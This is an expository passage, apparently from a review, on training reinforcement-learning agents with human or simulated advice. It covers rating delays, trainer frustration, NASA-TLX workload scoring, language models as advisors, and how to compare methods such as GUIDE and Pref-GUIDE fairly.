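The students knew the best strategy, so Bignold and colleagues suspected that the ratings were often wrong because they arrived late. In Mountain Car, the right push is usually the same in neighbouring states, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is often still correct. A late rating applies to a later action, which often differs from the one the student judged because an untrained agent picks its actions largely at random. This explanation fits where the wrong suggestions were concentrated, in the middle of the valley, where the right direction changes.

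The difference in accuracy therefore depends partly on the task and the half-second limit. In a maze that turns at every other square, late suggestions would often be wrong too. Giving people more time per step should make ratings more accurate but would also lengthen the session, so a comparison should report accuracy and time together.

About 66 per cent of the ratings were positive, and every student gave at least 57 per cent positive ratings. Bignold and colleagues treated any share above 50 per cent as a bias towards praise. However, an unbiased rater would also give 66 per cent positive ratings to an agent that chose correctly 66 per cent of the time. Measuring the bias requires comparing each rating with the action it was meant for.

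Constant questions can also reduce accuracy. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people became bored and frustrated when an agent kept asking them questions. Some said they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching.

### What makes an agent frustrating to teach

Krening measured frustration directly in the experiment that compared the Newtonian agent with Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping. The 24 participants included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each participant trained both agents by voice, in one of two orders, and stopped training each one when it did what they intended or when they wanted to quit.

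The Newtonian agent accepted four words of action advice: "up", "down", "left" and "right". The policy-shaping agent accepted critique in any words, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time". A language program that Stanford researchers had trained on film reviews classified each remark as positive or negative.

After training each agent, participants scored it from 0 to 10 on frustration, performance, intelligence, how clearly it used their input and how quickly it responded. The agent that took action advice did significantly better on all five. People made about the same number of remarks to each agent, so counting them would have made the two agents seem about equally demanding.

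Participants' comments in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) help explain the difference. People disliked feeling powerless, not understanding why the agent acted as it did, and being limited to praise and criticism. One said that with critique they couldn't stop the agent from jumping into the radioactive pit and could only object afterwards.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from replacing critique with action advice. The Newtonian agent also obeyed every hint, followed it for several steps and remembered it. Only the critique agent needed software to judge whether a remark was positive, so misjudged remarks could have made that agent seem unresponsive.

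#### Four ways of following the same hint

A second experiment separated some of these causes. Another group of 24 participants trained four versions of a Q-learning agent by saying "left", "right", "up" or "down". One version followed a hint for five steps, and another for one step. The third decided at random whether to follow the hint, over five steps. The last waited two seconds before following the hint for five steps.

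People found the delayed version the most frustrating and rated it worst for clarity, speed of response and intelligence. The version that followed each hint immediately, for five steps, was the least frustrating. It also earned more reward than the delayed and random versions, in less time and with less input. Feigh and Krening observed that people performed worst with the versions they liked least. Frustration may not be the cause, because a hint that takes effect two seconds late can also send the agent the wrong way.

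These results suggest a drawback of arbiters that choose at random whether to follow advice, as Lin and colleagues' does. Krening found that people were more frustrated when the agent followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. But an agent that always follows advice has no protection against bad advice. The designer could have the agent show when it has deliberately chosen its own action, which might at least keep people from thinking that it had not received their advice, though neither experiment tested this.

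In both experiments, participants could see the whole map and usually knew the best route. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* summarises the earlier finding as a strong link between people's satisfaction and how quickly an agent responds and how well it follows their advice. It then tested tasks in which part of the situation is hidden, with the hypothesis that the link would not hold there. People whose hints are partly guesses may have less reason to want an agent that follows them.

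These studies also did not measure mental effort separately. Frazier and Riedl cite the first as showing that persistent advice can significantly reduce people's cognitive load, but its questionnaire asked about frustration and the four other impressions, and people can find an agent pleasant to train even when it requires close attention.

### Asking people about mental effort

The standard questionnaire for mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland designed for aviation and published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. NASA's manual defines the overall score as a weighted average of these ratings.

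To set the weights, each person goes through every pair of scales and picks the one that is closer to their own idea of workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose someone trains two agents and rates each scale from 0 to 100, where a higher performance rating means they were less satisfied with the performance.

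| Scale | Weight | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Mental demand | 4 | 60 | 90 |
| Effort | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Time pressure | 2 | 40 | 70 |
| Performance | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Weighted score** | | **60** | **52** |
| **Plain average** | | **45** | **45** |

Researchers often leave out the weights and use the plain average because it is simpler. Here the plain average makes the agents look equal, although one is annoying and the other is exhausting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a single total can hide the individual causes of workload. Reporting all six ratings lets the designer see those causes and what to fix.

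The weights don't measure how much more one scale matters to a person than another. Anyone who ranks the six scales consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the most important scale always makes up a third of their total weight.

*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the questionnaire. In 29 of them, researchers compared the plain average with the weighted score. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

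#### What a score can't tell the designer

A workload score of 60 means little by itself. Hart notes that ratings depend on what people did just before, that some people use only part of the scale, and that there is no agreed point at which workload becomes too high. It is safer to compare scores from the same people on both systems, with half starting on each, as Krening did. Hart also warns that researchers who change the NASA-TLX scales have to test the new version before relying on it. The same caution applies to Feigh and Krening's questions, which they adapted from a common workload scale.

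There are also doubts about the original. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review for researchers in human-robot interaction, gives it 38 per cent on a checklist for how well a questionnaire was developed. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, compared it with a newer questionnaire for mental workload in a human-computer interaction experiment. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to researchers in the field.

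Two similar scores on the questionnaire don't establish that two methods are equally demanding. Hart writes that it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a real difference or there was no difference. Measures such as response times and the number of mistakes late in a session can help, although someone may keep up their performance by working harder.

An easy task can still be tiring. Hart points out that watching for rare events can produce an extremely high workload because it is boring. In the Minecraft account, the person who gives advice at 1 per cent of steps watches for 36.8 hours and makes a suggestion every 50 seconds on average. That might be harder to bear than the busier job of giving advice at 5 per cent of steps.

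### Using a language model as the advisor

Boredom and frustration are reasons to give the job of advising to a large language model, which generates text in response to a written prompt. The agent's program first has to describe the state in words. At the junction in the small maze, the prompt could give the goal, the walls around the agent and its last few moves, and ask for one of the words "up", "down", "left" or "right". The agent's program then matches the reply to an action and rejects any reply that doesn't match one.

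The advice can only be as good as the prompt's description of the state. If the prompt lists only the walls next to the agent, the model lacks the information to identify the side passage as a dead end. If the prompt includes the whole map, the model can work out the route, though it may still make a mistake. When the state is an image, the designer needs a model that accepts images or another program to describe them, and a wrong description can lead to wrong advice.

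#### Estimating how sure the model is

A model's reply may sound confident but be a guess. The agent can check by asking the same question several times, with settings that let the model's answers vary. If the model answers "right" seven times and "up" three times, the answers have an entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four directions were equally common. Some models also provide the probability of each possible next word, which gives similar information from a single request. The agent can follow the advice less often when the entropy is high, or multiply these probabilities by those from its own policy, much as Trick and colleagues combined speech and gestures.

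Repeated answers measure how consistent the model is, not how often it is right. A model that misreads the map the same way every time gives ten identical wrong answers, which have an entropy of 0. Answers to reworded questions aren't independent either, including those whose consensus the robot policy followed.

The designer therefore has to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in states where the right action is known. If the model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer should be right about 90 per cent of the time. The designer should also vary the order in which the prompt lists the actions. If the model's choice changes with the order, part of its preference has nothing to do with the maze.

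#### What the model costs

Replacing the person with a language model in the Minecraft example at 5 per cent would take 12,500 questions, or 125,000 requests if the program asks each question ten times. Sent one after another at one second each, the requests would take 34.7 hours, as long as the agent's movements. Sending each group of ten at the same time would reduce this to 3.5 hours. If a prompt and its reply together contain 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the run would use 37.5 million tokens.

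Storing the answers can reduce these numbers when states recur. In the version of Mountain Car with 400 states, ten requests per state come to at most 4,000. However, the program would also store the model's mistakes.

A language model also can't replace people in tests of how an agent feels to work with. In 2018, before today's language models existed, Krening raised three objections to more elaborate simulated advisors: people differ, so researchers would need several advisors that contradict each other; a program may give input that a person can't or won't give; and a program is unlikely to reproduce a person's frustration. A model can now write that it is annoyed, but that doesn't measure how a person would feel after an hour with the agent.

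### What people still have to do

Someone has to write the prompt, choose what it includes and find out how often the advice is right. If the model is right about 80 per cent of the time, a person could estimate its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, by checking a random sample of 250 answers. At 13 seconds per answer (ten to understand the situation and three to decide), the check would take 54 minutes. Answering all 12,500 questions at the same pace would take a person 45.1 hours.

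But a sample of this size will probably miss rare mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 would send the agent into a pit, the 12,500 answers contain 12 or 13 such mistakes, and the sample has a 78 per cent chance of including none of them. The person could also review every answer that applies near a pit or contradicts the learned policy. Those answers are not typical, so the estimate of overall accuracy should exclude them.

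The checks need repeating when the task, the prompt or the model changes. If the model is nearly always right, the reviewer has to look for rare errors in a long series of good answers, the kind of watching Hart describes as very tiring. The reviewer may also start to approve answers without thinking. One precaution is to have reviewers choose an action before they see the model's advice. This takes longer than approving an answer but gives an independent judgement to compare with the advice.

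## Comparing methods across tasks

Most researchers have shown which method makes the best use of human advice only for a task they chose themselves. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey tabulates 22 selected approaches, 15 of which were tested in a single environment. If one method halves the training time in Pac-Man and another cuts it by a third on a robot, the difference may come from the task, the advisor or the learning algorithm.

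### What to hold equal

Methods being compared should use the same learner, including its network, memory and exploration schedule, and researchers should put equal effort into tuning each. Otherwise, a method with a stronger learning algorithm can score higher without making better use of the advice. Comparing both methods with a third agent that has the same learner but no advisor shows how much the advice helped.

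Both methods should also get the same advice. If both accept ratings, the experimenter can record one person's ratings and give them to both. This works only if the agents learn from the recorded experience, because an agent that gathers its own experience soon reaches states that the recording doesn't cover. If the methods need different signals, the advisors should at least have the same knowledge. When Bignold and colleagues compared stored hints with rules, their two simulated advisors gave the same information in different forms.

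When methods are compared, each agent should get the same number of environment steps and the same amount of the person's time. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes such a test, in which an installer helped train a simulated robot. Every method that learned by acting ran for three hours at ten steps per second, or 108,000 steps. But each method had only one training session, so a method could look better than the others by luck. The average assembly time also covers only successful attempts, so a method that succeeds only from easy starting positions looks better than it is.

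The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If the success rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 29 points with five runs per method and about 13 points with 20. When people give the advice, the number of people matters more than the number of runs.

The final test should take place without the advisor. Researchers can also continue training after the advisor leaves to see whether the agent keeps improving or loses what it gained.

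### The same results against human time

Suppose a person helps two agents learn the same task. The person watches agent A throughout, which takes one minute per attempt. Agent B requests advice only when it is unsure, which takes an average of 12 seconds of the person's time per attempt.

| Attempts | A: success | A: human minutes | B: success | B: human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 20 | 20% | 4 |
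| 40 | 60% | 40 | 35% | 8 |
| 60 | 75% | 60 | 50% | 12 |
| 80 | 85% | 80 | 60% | 16 |
| 100 | 90% | 100 | 70% | 20 |

Method A has a higher success rate throughout when the results are plotted against the number of attempts, but method B has a higher rate when they are plotted against minutes of human help. After 20 minutes of help, B succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and A in 40 per cent.

To reach 70 per cent, agent A needs about 53 attempts and 53 minutes of a person's time, while agent B needs 100 attempts and 20 minutes. B is therefore better if avoiding an extra attempt is worth less than about 0.7 minutes of the person's time. That is likely in a simulator, but perhaps not on a robot that wears out.

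A study can also fix in advance how long people spend giving feedback. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each of two interfaces. One let them compare groups of behaviours, and the other showed two at a time. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If each interface were equally likely to produce the better policy, the group interface would win at least seven sessions 17 per cent of the time by chance, and the researchers did not claim statistical significance.

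Methods that perform similarly can also be compared by how much human effort they require. In *Easy-IIL* (2026), a program that had received one human demonstration operated most of the time, and the person intervened when the task was close to failing. This method performed comparably to standard takeover methods, and participants reported a lower workload.

### How to build a simulated advisor

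Simulated advisors are also useful for comparing methods because an experimenter can reset them, whereas people learn from one experiment to the next. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build them. The researcher models the advisor, connects it to the agent, and then varies the advisor's characteristics to see how the agent responds.

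The model can take three forms. A probabilistic advisor copies observed frequencies, so if people chose one action in 40 per cent of cases, it does too. A heuristic advisor follows rules, and a stochastic one changes over time. Any of these advisors should be able to give all the advice the intended users might give, and no other advice, and should sometimes behave unusually.

Bignold and colleagues list seven human characteristics to imitate: accuracy, availability (how often the advisor responds), delay, a preference for praise or criticism, preconceptions, uneven knowledge, and goals that shift over time. Their own demonstration varied only accuracy and availability. It covered 36 combinations of the two in Mountain Car, with 100 runs for each. Six of the combinations had zero availability, so they all tested the same agent without advice.

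The advisor rated each push, and the program added 1 to the reward for approval and subtracted 1 for disapproval. A few accurate ratings helped a great deal, and further ones helped less and less. The largest loss came when accuracy fell to 40 per cent, because the agent then earns more by pushing the wrong way. Each step subtracts 1 point, so with a rating at every step and 60 per cent accuracy, a correct push earns −0.8 on average and a wrong one −1.2. At 40 per cent these figures swap. The 50 per cent threshold therefore applies to reward shaping with two possible ratings, and an arbiter or a task with more actions would need its own test.

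### Errors with a pattern

In Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car trial with 20 students, wrong suggestions clustered in the middle of the valley, and students responded more often in states that the agent reached only after learning to drive well. A simulated advisor with random errors and constant availability reproduces neither pattern.

In the small maze, two advisors who are both right 90 per cent of the time along the route can have very different effects on an agent that follows every hint. If each hint has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other directions, the agent gets out in 11.5 moves on average. If the advisor is instead right on nine of the route's ten squares but always says "up" at the junction, the agent never gets out.

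People's standards also change during a session. Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play that were at least 100 steps apart. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, though inattention could also explain the differences. Tiredness may also cause more errors. Bignold and colleagues mention it as a problem in human trials but did not measure how fast accuracy falls.

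Some researchers now simulate more than random errors. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulates one person who gives less weight to the end of a stretch of behaviour and another who gives less weight to its beginning. A designer could go further by recording a small group of people, calculating their error rate for each part of the task and each part of the session, and building a simulated advisor with those rates.

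Simulated advice isn't always misleading. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports only a small difference between training one method on simulated and human ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards. For comparing methods, it is more useful to check whether they rank in the same order when human advice replaces simulated advice. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) allows this check for takeovers, because its driving tests used both real people and trained networks in their place.

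### Fifty trainers and three games

Most early studies of live ratings had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Participants rated the agent continuously by moving the mouse over a scale, and the program added the rating to the task's reward. After ten minutes the participant stopped, and a network that had learned to predict their ratings supplied the ratings for another ten.

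The agents learned from images in three games. One was a version of Bowling. In the second, the agent searched a maze for treasure and could see only the areas it had explored. In the third, it chased an opponent through a maze. In both maze games, the agent earned 10 points for success and lost 1 point per step. Ratings ranged from −1 to 1, so constant praise could only cancel the penalty for each step. This should have prevented the loops that praise can cause in reward shaping.

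Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG, the same learning algorithm without advice, and with a version of Deep TAMER that they updated and adapted to continuous actions. Human trainers spent equal time on GUIDE and Deep TAMER. In Bowling, all three methods performed similarly. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's and, averaged over all 50 trainers, up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's.

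The comparison with DDPG is good evidence that the ratings helped. The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because GUIDE also used the task's reward, collected continuous ratings instead of separate key presses, and assumed a fixed delay instead of spreading each rating over a time window. Any of these differences could explain part of GUIDE's lead. The near-tie in Bowling is also uncertain because each measurement came from a single game, compared with 100 attempts in the mazes.

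The 15 people who scored highest on six short tests, including mental rotation and reaction time, trained better agents than the group as a whole. If different people use each method, one method may get the better trainers by chance. Random assignment reduces this risk in a large study, but in a small one each person should train agents with every method.

### After the trainers leave

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the ratings of these 50 people and the agents saved when the ratings stopped. The methods therefore started from the same agents and advice, and differed only in how they turned the old ratings into a reward for further training. Training then continued without people for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze.

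GUIDE's network predicts the rating itself, which is difficult if the person's standards change. Ji and Chen instead compared ratings that a person had given within the same five seconds. Ten ratings produce 45 pairs, and the program treats a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. With ratings from the 15 top-scoring trainers, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt.

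In a second version, the networks trained on each person's ratings voted on which of two stretches of behaviour was better. This version did best in every game, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. But each agent used ratings from 50 people, which in the mazes took 500 minutes of human time, compared with ten for GUIDE. This much human time is easier to justify if many agents have to learn the same task, because they can share the ratings.

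### Six kinds of feedback in ten tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared the signals themselves. A program produced six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- choices between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- choices between two such groups

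For each kind, they trained a network on 10,000 pieces of feedback to predict reward, then trained an agent with the predicted reward alone. Six of the ten tasks involved simulated walking or swimming bodies, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. They repeated everything with five sets of feedback.

No kind of feedback was best on every task. The two kinds of description generally did well, but demonstrations did best with the simulated swimmer. Descriptions were also less affected by added errors than ratings and choices were. Averaging the predictions from all six kinds matched the best single kind for HalfCheetah, a running body with two legs, but gave average results or worse for the two-legged Walker2d.

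The 10,000 pieces of feedback would take a person different amounts of time depending on their type. Ratings at five seconds each would take 13.9 hours, while corrections at 30 seconds each would take 83.3 hours. The program also calculated each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, which a person could hardly estimate, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in practice is difficult. They simulated errors by adding random noise to the underlying values, which they call a simple assumption. The ranking therefore applies when each method receives the same number of answers from a program, and it could change if each received the same amount of human time.

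The study also shows why a comparison has to measure the agent's behaviour. In the four-legged Ant task, the predicted rewards closely matched the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. With a simulated humanoid, the match was weaker, but some agents came close to expert performance.

### Results by kind of task

The next table puts these studies beside earlier comparisons.

| Kind of task | Comparison | Advisor | Result |
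|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid games | Advise and three other uses of ratings, in Pac-Man and Frogger | Program | All helped when ratings were perfect, and Advise helped most |
| | Newtonian advice and Advise, in a rescue game | 24 people | Newtonian agent took less time to train and earned more reward |
| Mazes seen through pixels | Lin and colleagues' arbiter and no advice | Program | Faster learning on the hard map, no gain on the easy one |
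| | Newtonian advice, Feedback Arbitration and no advice, in Minecraft | Program | Both kinds of advice helped, and Newtonian advice was fastest |
| | GUIDE, Deep TAMER and no advice | 50 people | GUIDE had the highest success rate |
| Continuous control | PPMP, D-COACH and no advice | Program | PPMP learned fastest and tolerated wrong corrections |
| | Stored advice matched by exact state, cluster or encoder | Program | Encoders were fastest early on in Ant, but lost reward later in the pendulum task |
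| | Six kinds of feedback, mostly with simulated bodies | Program | No kind was best everywhere |
| Partly hidden states | Inferring a weak advisor's reliability, obeying it and no advice, in Tag | Program | −8.0, −13.7 and −10.7 points |
| | Stored advice in Ant with the robot's speed hidden | Program | Encoders had an especially large early lead |
| Physical robots | HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, on five tasks | Human operators | 100% success, compared with 2% to 95% |
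| | Two ways of combining speech and gestures | 10 people | Multiplying probabilities was faster with six people and made little difference with four |

The table gives some support for the idea that advice helps most where exploration is hard. The best evidence is the contrast between Lin and colleagues' two maps, because the learner and the advisor stayed the same. GUIDE's results are also consistent with this idea. Bowling gives a score after every roll, while the maze agents had to find something before they were rewarded. After two minutes of ratings, GUIDE's agents were covering more of the maze than DDPG's, though the difference later disappeared. However, Bowling differs from the mazes in many other ways, and two studies are too few to estimate how the benefit grows with difficulty.

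The results for Tag and PPMP also favour agents that can discount bad advice, but no study in the table tested PPMP and the agent that inferred reliability on the same task.

The table can't be used to rank the methods overall, because none of them appears in all five kinds of task. Its robot results are about takeovers and combining signals, so they don't show whether an arbiter that works in a simulated maze would also work on a robot arm.

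Several direct comparisons seem to be missing. One would test Lin and colleagues' arbiter, DRoP and LUNAA with the same learner and the same human advice, including people's consistent mistakes. Another would have a person, a language model and a program with random errors advise the same agent, and plot the results against the cost of each. The most basic would have the same people use ratings, action advice and takeovers for equal lengths of time.

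That last study is feasible. If 30 people used each signal for 20 minutes, one task would take 30 hours of human time. Five people could use the signals in each of the six possible orders, so that practice and tiredness would not favour one signal. Running the study on both an easy and a hard version of the same maze would take 60 hours and show whether the best signal depends on how hard the reward is to find.
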